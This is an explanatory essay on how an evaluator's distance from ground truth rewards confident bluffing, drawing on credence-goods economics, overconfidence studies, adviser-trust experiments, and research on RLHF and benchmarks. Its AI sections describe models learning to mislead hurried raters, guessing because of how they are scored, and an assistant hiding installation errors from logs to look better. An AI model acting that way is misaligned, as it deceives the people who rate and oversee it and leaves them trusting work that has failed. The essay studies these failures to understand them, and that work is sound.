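# How an evaluator's distance from ground truth rewards confident bluffing in humans and models

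## What separates an evaluator from the truth of an answer

People often reward work they cannot check when they hire an adviser, promote an employee or choose between two answers from an AI system. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied this situation, and a common worry is that sounding sure can be rewarded more than being right when wrong answers rarely come to light. How justified that worry is depends on what keeps the evaluator from finding out whether an answer is true.

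A furniture maker is deciding whether to build a second factory, which will pay off only if demand rises by half within five years. She asks two consultants whether it will. One says yes, with 90% confidence, and shows her a growth curve. The other also says yes, but with 60% confidence, and keeps bringing up house prices. She has to decide this month, and both consultants will have been paid long before anyone knows whether demand rose enough.

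In the furniture maker's case, the ground truth is actual demand. More generally, it is whether an answer, forecast or piece of work is in fact correct. The evaluator is whoever decides the reward. Here that is the furniture maker, but elsewhere it may be a manager, a group, a paid rater, a user or another AI model. Accuracy is how often an adviser is right, confidence is how sure the adviser claims or appears to be, and calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy.

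Suppose each consultant has made 100 forecasts of this kind and was right 60 times. The one who said 60% every time is calibrated, while the one who said 90% every time is equally accurate but overconfident by 30 percentage points. Calibration alone doesn't prove insight, since someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but no help. With the full record, the furniture maker could see the difference between the consultants at once. Even ten outcomes would nearly settle it, because a genuine 90% forecaster gets six or fewer right out of ten only about 1% of the time. But she will see only one outcome, five years late, and it will tell her much less. A forecaster who deserved to say 90% would still miss one time in ten, and the overconfident consultant misses four times in ten, so a miss is only four times as likely from him.

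Distance from ground truth is how hard it is for the evaluator to learn whether the work was correct. One way to measure its effect is the detection rate, *d*, the probability that the evaluator recognises a wrong answer as wrong. If she must accept or reject every answer, her false positive rate, the share of wrong answers she accepts, is 1 − *d*.

### Four sources of distance

Sometimes evaluators could find the correct answer but lack the time or money to do so. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers to questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). These evaluators had three minutes, while the panels of three to five readers who had determined the correct answers had no time limit. In a parallel task with computer programs, the benchmark supplied 34 tests per problem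 on average, while evaluators in a pilot study wrote 2.4 simple ones. Wen and colleagues note that untimed expert judgement is too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation.

Delay is a separate obstacle, and money does little to remove it. *Experts* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is about how a layperson should choose between rival experts. Goldman gives the example of a solar eclipse predicted over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. A layperson today can only guess whether the prediction is right, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Goldman calls such a statement "esoteric" for laypeople now and "exoteric" for them later. Evaluators usually have to decide and pay while the statement is still esoteric.

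An outcome can also arrive on time without showing whether the advice was good. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that brake shoes changed too early work just as well as those changed after the old ones had failed. A wisdom tooth, on the other hand, may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. The furniture maker has the same problem. If demand rises because a competitor's warehouse burned down, the confident consultant appears to have been right.

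The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen focuses on evaluators who lack expertise. *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (Nguyen, 2018) calls a field "obvious" if outsiders can judge its results. Planes rarely fall down, so outsiders have grounds to trust aeronautical engineers and the licences they give one another. In a "subtle" field, outsiders have no such test. Nguyen, for example, cannot tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage, though software that checks formal proofs now offers outsiders a partial solution. Some subtle fields gain credibility through obvious ones, as particle physics does through working nuclear reactors. A field with neither a test outsiders can use nor such a link is a "cognitive island", where one must already be an expert to find the experts. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely cases, and suggests that high finance before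 the mortgage crash came close to being one. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided.

How hard an answer is to produce doesn't determine how hard it is to check. Landing a spacecraft on the moon was extraordinarily hard, and there were indefinitely many wrong ways to try it, yet anybody could see whether the craft had landed. Goldman uses this case to show how a novice can identify real expertise without acquiring any, because success at such a task is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. It is just as common for an easy task to be hard to check. A taxi driver who knows the city can easily find the shortest route, but a passenger who arrived that morning can't tell whether the driver took it. So a harder problem makes bluffing easier to get away with only if the answer is also harder for the evaluator to check.

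### Search, experience and credence goods

Since the 1970s, economists have classified goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished search goods, which the buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, which the buyer can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second, and treats petrol as an ordinary good because everyone knows what it is and where to get it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which the buyer cannot reliably judge even afterwards.

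The term has since taken on two meanings. In the sense Dulleck and colleagues adopt, buyers can tell how well things turned out but not whether they received what they needed. For example, a car may run well with a new engine, but the owner cannot tell whether it needed only an adjustment. In the other sense, buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna. Advice can be a credence good in either sense. A client may not know whether a contract needed the extra clauses, or whether the lawyer looked up the cases.

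AI answers fall all along the scale. A suggested crossword entry is close to a search good, because the solver can see whether it fits before writing it in. A piece of code can be both an experience good and a credence good, since a bug that crashes it shows up on the first run but a security flaw can stay hidden until someone exploits it. Erlei (2025) applies the credence-goods framework to AI advisers in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, reasoning that consumers who rely on a language model for expert knowledge cannot adequately evaluate its expertise.

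How easily buyers can judge a good's quality depends on their expertise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to undergo one of seven major surgical operations. This is consistent with surgeons recommending fewer needless operations to patients who can question the diagnosis, although doctors' families may also differ in health or in their willingness to have surgery.

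### Lying, bluffing and sincere overconfidence

The basic credence-goods models apply only partly here because they assume the expert always knows the right answer. Erlei's experiments, for instance, give each expert a free diagnosis that is always correct, so the only open question is whether the expert will act on it honestly. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside experts who differ in their ability to diagnose, though they grant that the problem may matter just as much. The furniture maker's consultants are among the cases they set aside, since neither consultant knows what future demand will be.

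An unwarranted "90%, build the factory" can come from lying, bluffing or sincere overconfidence. A consultant is lying if he expects demand to fall but gives that answer because he owns shares in the construction firm. He is bluffing if he has never studied the furniture trade and answers as if he had. Bluffing here means answering as if one knew when one's own chance of being right is low, so the term can apply to an AI model whether or not the model has beliefs. A consultant is sincerely overconfident if he has worked hard and believes the figure without good enough grounds.

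The furniture maker hears the same sentence from all three consultants. She can base their pay only on what she observes, so if she observes what they say and how they say it but never the outcome, she can't pay them differently. Knowing the outcome wouldn't reveal their motives, but it would make their pay depend on the truth, and all three would lose something if demand stayed flat. She also can't tell whether a consultant who abstains, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know", is being honest about a hard question or just knows less than the others. How much a bluffer gains over an abstainer depends on *d* and on how much she pays for an admission of doubt.

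Evaluators in this position still have to choose, and many use the confidence heuristic, taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy. Confidence is useful evidence when advisers know their own limits and report them honestly, but it is easy to fake. Goldman allows that a quick, smooth reply may suggest mastery of a subject, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have the same polish without the knowledge. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar among Reddit users with legal problems. A minority checked an AI system's advice against other models, and some took it to an online community before acting. Others acted on its lawyer-like form and emotional reassurance alone. People who post about legal problems on Reddit are not a random sample, so the study is better evidence that such reliance happens than of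 how common it is.

Sincere overconfidence is probably the hardest of the three to root out, because distance from the truth affects the adviser too. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that how good an expert's intuition is likely to be depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had the chance to learn it. Robin Hogarth calls settings with accurate, reliable feedback "kind" and those where feedback is absent or biased "wicked". His example of a kind setting, quoted in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015), is meteorology, where forecasters soon find out whether it rained. A consultant whose forecasts come due in five years, after he has moved on to other clients, may never discover that the predictions he makes with 90% confidence come true only 60% of the time.

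### Three forms of overconfidence

Psychologists' measures of overconfidence do not always agree. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts the literature into three forms. A student who thinks she answered five quiz questions correctly, when she answered three, shows overestimation. If she thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her, she shows overplacement. Overprecision is too much certainty about any belief. When researchers ask people many questions like the length of the Nile, and request a range that is 90% sure to contain each answer, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy found, about 64% examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

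The most common method does not distinguish between two of these. Experimenters ask a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then ask the person how likely she is to be right. Someone who is too sure of her answer is both overestimating her performance and overstating the precision of her knowledge. The consultant's 90% is ambiguous in the same way.

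Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy explain this by supposing that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they rely on prior expectations, more heavily for others than for themselves. Suppose a student expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is hard and she leaves with the correct impression that she scored 1. If she gives her prior expectation a weight of 0.3 when estimating her own score and 0.5 when estimating other people's, she estimates 2.2 for herself and 3 for them. She overestimates her score but still believes she did worse than the others. After an easy quiz on which she scored 9, the same weights give 7.8 for herself and 7 for others, so she underestimates her score but believes she did better than the others.

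Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes each. On hard quizzes, the students scored 0.71 on average and believed they had scored 1.50. On easy ones, they scored 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. The experimenters paid for these estimates under a proper scoring rule, a payment scheme in which reporting one's true belief earns the most on average. The students therefore overestimated their scores on hard quizzes even though they had nothing to gain by bluffing. To support the claim that evaluators cause overconfidence by rewarding it, a study would have to show that people become more overconfident when the evaluator cannot check their answers, not just that they are overconfident on hard questions.

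### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

With AI models, the evaluator's judgement can shape the adviser directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first rate a model's answers, often by picking the better of two. Having people rate every answer produced in training would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the model they want to improve, called the policy, to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

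Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, how a hurried person rates it, and what an automatic stand-in for that person predicts. Training pushes up only the last. For their programming task, they built the stand-in from the two simplest tests for each problem and checked it against the judgements of student programmers who had ten minutes per program. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another, 0.59 with the stand-in, and 0.49 with actual correctness. These correlations are modest and come from only ten students, but the students agreed with each other more than with the truth, which means that they shared some errors, and training can push a policy towards shared errors.

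Training can reward confident bluffing without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues call it "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", when ordinary training makes a model better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong. They list assertive, flattering and long-winded answers among the flawed ones that raters tend to approve. If raters do favour assertive mistakes, the reward model can learn that preference from their ratings, and training will then favour assertive answers whether or not the policy represents the false ones as false.

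## When claiming to know pays better than admitting doubt

Either of the furniture maker's consultants could have told her that he didn't know what demand would be. Whether saying so would have cost him money depends on how likely he was to be right, how often she recognises a wrong answer, and what he loses when she does. A small model shows how these three factors combine.

### The break-even point

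Suppose a consultant earns 1 if the furniture maker accepts his answer and 0 if he abstains. If she catches him in an error, he loses *L* in damages or lost business. His answer is right with probability *p*, and she catches a wrong answer with probability *d*, the detection rate. To keep the algebra short, suppose also that he earns the full 1 when she misses an error and that she never rejects a correct answer. The numbers below are illustrative.

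A right answer earns 1. A wrong one earns 1 if she misses it and −*L* if she catches it, which averages 1 − *d*(1 + *L*). Since he is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, answering earns him on average

1 − (1 − *p*) · *d* · (1 + *L*).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which means when

*p* > 1 − 1/(*d*(1 + *L*)).

If *d* is 1/(1 + *L*) or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so he gains by answering no matter how small his chance of being right.

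This example uses *L* = 3, so a caught error loses three times what an accepted answer earns. The third column shows how the consultants who are right 60% of the time would do.

| Detection rate *d* | Answering pays if *p* is above | Average payoff at *p* = 0.6 | *L* needed for a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.92 | 79 |

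When the client catches every error, a consultant should answer only if he is more than 75% likely to be right. If she catches half of them, the threshold falls to 50%, so a consultant whose chance of being right is between 50% and 75% now profits from answering. At *d* = 0.25 the threshold reaches zero, and even a consultant who has never studied the furniture trade earns more by bluffing than by admitting it. The client could restore the 75% threshold by raising *L* to 15. But if she caught only one error in twenty, she would need an *L* of 79, and few clients can make an adviser pay 79 times his fee for a mistake.

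Relaxing the assumptions can raise or lower the threshold. Suppose the evaluator also mistakes 10% of correct answers for errors and penalises them just as heavily. At *L* = 3 and *d* = 0.5, the threshold then rises from 50% to 62.5%, which deters some bluffers but also silences some consultants who are right more often than not. The model also treats *d* as fixed. If people check confident advisers less, as some experiments suggest, sounding sure reduces a bluffer's risk of exposure and so lowers the threshold.

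The model also assumes that the consultant knows *p*. When *d* = 1 and *L* = 3, a consultant who is right 60% of the time but believes he is right 90% of the time expects to earn 0.6 per answer, but loses 0.6 on average. The penalty won't stop him from answering until he notices the losses or runs out of money.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Bluffing can be worthwhile even when the evaluator has the answer key. If *L* = 0, the threshold is zero or less at every detection rate, including *d* = 1, because a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank. This is the position of a consultant whose worst outcome is refunding his fee, or a student taking an exam without negative marking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the tests developers use put language models in the same position.

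When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. His birthday is in autumn.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that isn't in the text. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the text contains no errors. They use the facts that appear once to estimate how many are missing from the text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

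That explains why a model has gaps, but not why it fills them with dates instead of saying "I don't know". Later training could teach it to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several methods, including RLHF, reduce hallucinations. They think progress is slow because most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and a blank always scores 0. So if two models know the same things, but one admits uncertainty while the other always guesses, the guesser gets the higher score.

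*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini scored slightly higher when measured by accuracy alone.

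The 2025 paper reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, which asks difficult academic questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so even WildBench may score "I don't know" below a partly invented answer.

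As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose explicit confidence targets. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. These values of *L* put the break-even point at *t* when *d* = 1. Some exams already work this way, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, and the American SAT once did.

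The scheme depends on graders who recognise wrong answers. Many benchmarks use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues note that these sometimes pass long wrong answers. If a grader catches a fraction *d* of wrong answers, a stated target of *t* produces an actual threshold of 1 − (1 − *t*)/*d*. A grader that catches 90% of errors lowers a 75% target only to about 72%, but one that catches half lowers it to 50%.

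Kalai and colleagues show in the 2026 paper that a penalty of *L* for an error has the same effect on the decision to answer as awarding *L*/(1 + *L*) for "I don't know" and nothing for an error. A furniture maker who can't impose penalties could therefore pay consultants for admitting they don't know. But at *d* = 0.25, she would have to pay 94% of the full fee for that admission to keep the threshold at 75%, which would attract many consultants with no useful knowledge.

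The 2026 paper also tested how the scoring rule affects a technique for reducing hallucinations. Four models then at the frontier, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, each answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading this cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. When the question stated how much abstaining was worth, the technique improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.)

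Without the technique, the models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. At penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. Stating the penalty therefore made the models more cautious but did not make them calibrated. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised and used default settings throughout, so it is a poor guide to which model is best. It is better evidence that the scoring rule can determine whether a useful technique looks worth adopting. It remains unclear how much of models' guessing comes from benchmarks and how much comes from other parts of training.

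### Raters who see only part of what happened

RLHF often has no answer key and uses raters' preferences instead. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what happens when the raters see less than the AI system they are rating.

In their model, the system takes a series of actions and sees everything that follows, while the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. The rater infers what probably happened and estimates how good it was. When comparing two logs, the rater tends to pick the one with the higher estimated value, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. The standard RLHF algorithm treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, it learns to score events by how good they appear in the log, and training then favours the policy that looks best.

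In one of their examples, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point to the user, and can now stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages so that a failed installation doesn't appear in the log. The user dislikes this, and a hidden failure subtracts *r* more points than a visible one. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. The rater's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure.

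Suppose the installation works half the time, *r* is 5 and suspicion is 20%.

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True average value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −1 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 1 | 5 |

A hidden failure is worth −9 in total, but the rater values it at −1 because they think it 80% likely that the assistant simply stopped. A failure that appears in the log gets −4. Training therefore favours hiding errors, although the user would be 2.5 points better off with the assistant that logs them.

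When the installation is worth attempting, hiding errors scores higher than logging them if the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + *r*), which is 50% here. Setting *L* = *r*/5 turns this threshold into the consultant's break-even rule, 1/(1 + *L*), with suspicion in place of the detection rate. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training with an artificial rater, the assistant switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly this threshold.

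Unlike detection, suspicion also lowers the scores of assistants that have done nothing wrong. Suppose the installation works only 20% of the time, so that stopping is best, and the rater's suspicion is 80%. An assistant that stops earns 1 point but appears to the rater to have earned −7. Trying the installation with full logging earns −1 on average, and the rater sees it as −1. Training then favours an attempt that isn't worth making, because the rater can see how it turned out.

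Lang and colleagues call hiding errors "deceptive inflation" and the wasteful display "overjustification". A trained policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, the rater overestimates it more on average and it looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if, by the same comparison, the rater underestimates it less but its true value is lower. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated both on episode 33 of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, using a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, see him working.

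Their main theorem gives conditions under which at least one of the two must occur. What happened must fully determine what the rater sees. The trained policy must be among the policies that look best to the rater, and the truly best policy must not be. The trained policy then has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value, so its gap between apparent and true value is larger. That gap equals the rater's average overestimation minus the average underestimation, so it can be larger only if the rater overestimates the trained policy more, underestimates it less, or both.

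The theorem doesn't establish how often looking good differs from being good, or which of the two failures will follow. It also assumes that training finds the best-looking policy, which real training may not do. Filan pointed out that if the truly best policy happens to teach the rater a lot, a policy that merely teaches less can count as deceptive under the definition. Emmons replied that the team had considered letting people choose a different policy for comparison, but worried that a bad choice would change what the definition meant.

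If raters' estimates always matched the true value, neither failure would arise. Emmons pointed out that even a perfectly rational rater can't always do this, because they can't judge what happens in a room without a camera. Correcting the algorithm isn't always enough either. Lang and colleagues tried a version of RLHF that accounted for exactly what the rater saw and believed. It found the best policy in three of four test cases, though they attribute one success to luck. Standard RLHF found it in none. In the remaining case, the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to determine what the user wanted. Outside a simulation, developers would also have to find out what each rater believed.

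### Incentive and selection

Rewards can produce bluffing through incentives or through selection. Advisers respond to an incentive when they bluff because they expect to be rewarded for it, like a student who fills in every blank because blanks earn nothing. Selection happens when evaluators keep the advisers who bluff, even if those advisers didn't foresee the reward.

In a hypothetical profession of 100 consultants, each faces one hard question a year and has a 30% chance of getting it right. Fifty always answer, because they sincerely think they know, and the other fifty always decline. Each year, clients drop anyone they catch in an error, along with 40% of those who decline. If clients catch a quarter of all errors, 82.5% of the consultants who answer survive each year, compared with 60% of those who decline. After three years, about 28 of the first group and 11 of the second remain.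 Consultants who always answer now make up over 70% of the profession, up from half, though nobody has lied or changed their habits. If clients caught every error, only about one of the fifty who always answer would remain after three years.

RLHF selects in much the same way, by making the kinds of answers that score well more likely, and the model needs no foresight either. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors deliberately left the agent's mental processes out of their definition so that it would cover behaviour learned by trial and error. The rater ends up with the same false belief whether or not the model intended it, though some readers may want to reserve "deceptive" for intentional acts.

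Selection also happens between models. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. A team that drops the answer-twice technique because it lowered accuracy makes its next model more likely to guess, even if everyone on the team would prefer an honest one.

A penalty that advisers don't know about can't act as an incentive or help them judge when to be careful, but it still affects which consultants keep their clients and which models developers keep. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Selection under a single hidden penalty would favour the same level of caution on both questions, whereas a model that can see the penalty for each question can guess at the acronym and decline to guess at the weight limit.

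## Experiments in which people can or cannot check their adviser

A consultant who bluffs expects his client to reward his confidence and not check his record. Psychologists have tested both expectations with invented advisers whose confidence and accuracy they set separately, so that the more confident adviser isn't also the more accurate one. Two hypotheses have guided the work. According to the confidence heuristic, people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy even when they have evidence that it isn't. According to the calibration hypothesis, they do so only until they learn how well an adviser's confidence matches his accuracy, and then hold misplaced confidence against him. Both hypotheses predict that people will favor the more confident adviser when they don't know who is accurate, but they differ on what happens once people learn of an adviser's errors.

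### Stock tips and testimony

Price and Stone (2004) named the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. Both advisers predicted the same direction for every stock, and both were right on 18 of 24. But the extreme adviser said 80% where the moderate one said 65%. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). The extreme adviser's confidence also affected students' estimates of how many predictions that adviser had gotten right.

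These students had seen the outcomes, but the outcomes didn't make overconfidence easy to spot, so the result is weaker evidence against the calibration hypothesis than it seems. On each of the 18 stocks that both advisers called correctly, the extreme adviser's figure was closer to what happened, so anyone judging stock by stock would have thought that adviser better three times out of four. To notice the overconfidence, a student had to compare the adviser's average confidence with a success rate of 75%.

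Experiments on witnesses made the errors much easier to see. For *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues gave 48 students one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some doubt. In half the versions, the witness also got a fact wrong, saying that a thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible than the hesitant one when there was no error, but less credible when there was one. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) adds that a prosecution witness who made the error but had admitted doubt was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no error.

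In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. Participants believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. Participants then found the uncertain witness more credible, although the mistakes had nothing to do with the accident.

Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The Benefits of Knowing What You Know*, explain this as a presumption of calibration. People assume that a speaker has good grounds for being confident until they get evidence against it. Young children seem to keep the assumption despite such evidence. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which five- and six-year-olds judged informants by their confidence and by their accuracy, but only adults marked down informants whose confidence was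 a poor guide to their accuracy.

Some adults distrust high confidence even when they have seen no error. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people inclined to reflective thinking rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who made several predictions could also appear more expert by lowering their average confidence, if they varied it more. A bluffer with a reflective client might therefore do best to feign a little doubt.

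### Guessing weights from photographs

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the stock and witness experiments had different results because the witnesses' errors were much easier to see. They tested this with a task that made feedback free, costly or unavailable.

Participants saw a photograph of a stranger's head and shoulders and estimated the person's weight by spreading 100% across 14 ten-pound intervals. An adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, then named one interval and a confidence level, and participants could revise their estimates. Accurate estimates earned up to two tickets per photograph in a lottery for $100. Confident advisers stated 95% confidence on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Half the advisers in each group always gave the correct interval, and the other half always missed it by 20 to 40 pounds.

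The first study, with 184 people, always gave feedback during the first five photographs. As the calibration hypothesis predicts, participants rated confident advisers as slightly more credible than less confident ones when the advisers were accurate (4.00 against 3.67 on a five-point scale), but less credible when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84).

In the second study, Sah and colleagues randomly assigned 377 people, over 90% of them students, to one of the three kinds of feedback. They measured persuasion by how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

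| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Persuasion by confident advisers | Persuasion by unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| One lottery ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, the difference between confident and unconfident advisers could easily be chance, but accuracy mattered a great deal. Accurate advisers scored 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53. Participants gave their lowest credibility rating, 2.39, to advisers who were confident and wrong, while those who were unconfident and wrong got 2.98. Among advisers who were right, the unconfident were rated almost as credible as the confident, at 4.27 against 4.41.

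Without feedback, accurate advisers were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones (0.77 versus 0.79), and participants found the two about equally credible. Confidence now raised credibility from 3.20 to 3.54 and greatly increased persuasion, as the last row of the table shows.

These ratings give a rough estimate of when false confidence helps an adviser. Sounding sure raises a wrong adviser's credibility by 0.34 points if nobody finds out, and lowers it by 0.59 if the evaluator sees every error. If advisers who sound sure and those who don't are equally likely to be exposed, sounding sure raises the average rating when the chance of exposure is below about 37%.

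### Which advisers people check

Confident advisers were less likely to be exposed, however. Participants in the costly condition could buy feedback before each of the five photographs, and it arrived after they had settled on an estimate. Among those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident adviser. On average, participants bought feedback on 13% of the confident advisers' answers and 32% of the unconfident advisers' answers. The adviser's accuracy had no effect on how often they bought it.

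So confidence can make an evaluator both more likely to accept a wrong answer and less likely to find out that it was wrong. The second effect lowers *d*, the detection rate, in the break-even rule for answering or abstaining. Suppose the penalty for a caught error is three times the reward for an accepted answer, and the evaluator can catch errors only by buying feedback. At a detection rate of 32%, an adviser must have slightly more than a 20% chance of being right for answering to be better than abstaining. At 13%, answering is better however little the adviser knows. Sounding sure may also increase the penalty for a caught error, as it did for the witnesses, but the penalty would have to rise from three to about nine times the reward to offset the lower detection rate.

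It is reasonable to check confident advisers less. Checking cost a ticket, half the most anyone could earn on a photograph, and if an adviser who claims 95% is honest and calibrated, checking will almost always confirm the answer. But a client who reasons this way never gets the evidence that would show her the confidence was unfounded.

Participants who bought no feedback followed confident advisers much more than unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42). Among those who bought it, confidence made no difference (0.67 against 0.68). This fits the idea that checking stops confidence from swaying people, but participants chose whether to buy feedback, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The difference in who bought feedback is firmer evidence, because Sah and colleagues assigned the confident and unconfident advisers at random.

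### AI advisers that are always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with AI advisers, varying the adviser's accuracy and whether participants received feedback. The experiments test how much an adviser's good or bad record matters when participants can't see it. They don't test the confidence heuristic itself, because they didn't vary how confident the adviser sounded.

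Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard enough that students got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI model, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. Its first four answers established its track record, and on the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant. Jones and colleagues measured how often it persuaded the participant.

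In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been very unsure about, a model that had been right four times persuaded 95% of students, one that had been right twice persuaded 80%, and one that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61%. The second experiment gave 128 students no feedback. The corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row barely made the model less persuasive.

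Since these two experiments took place at different times, the third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It was also a harder test of persuasion, because the model always argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Half the students had conversations with the model, while the others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer.

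| Condition | Persuaded by an adviser right four times | Persuaded by an adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, people followed the model that had always been wrong slightly more often than the one that had always been right, but the difference could have been chance. With feedback, a good record made a model much more persuasive. But the 67% who followed the reliable model all gave up a correct answer for a false one. Feedback had taught them which adviser was usually right, and that made them easier to mislead the one time it was wrong. An adviser with an excellent record can therefore persuade people with a bluff that would fail coming from a newcomer.

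The hints flatly stated "The correct answer is", but they persuaded only 17% of students overall, compared with 42% for conversations. Certainty alone evidently persuades far fewer students than certainty with an explanation. It is unknown how much less persuasive the explanations would have been if the model had hedged them.

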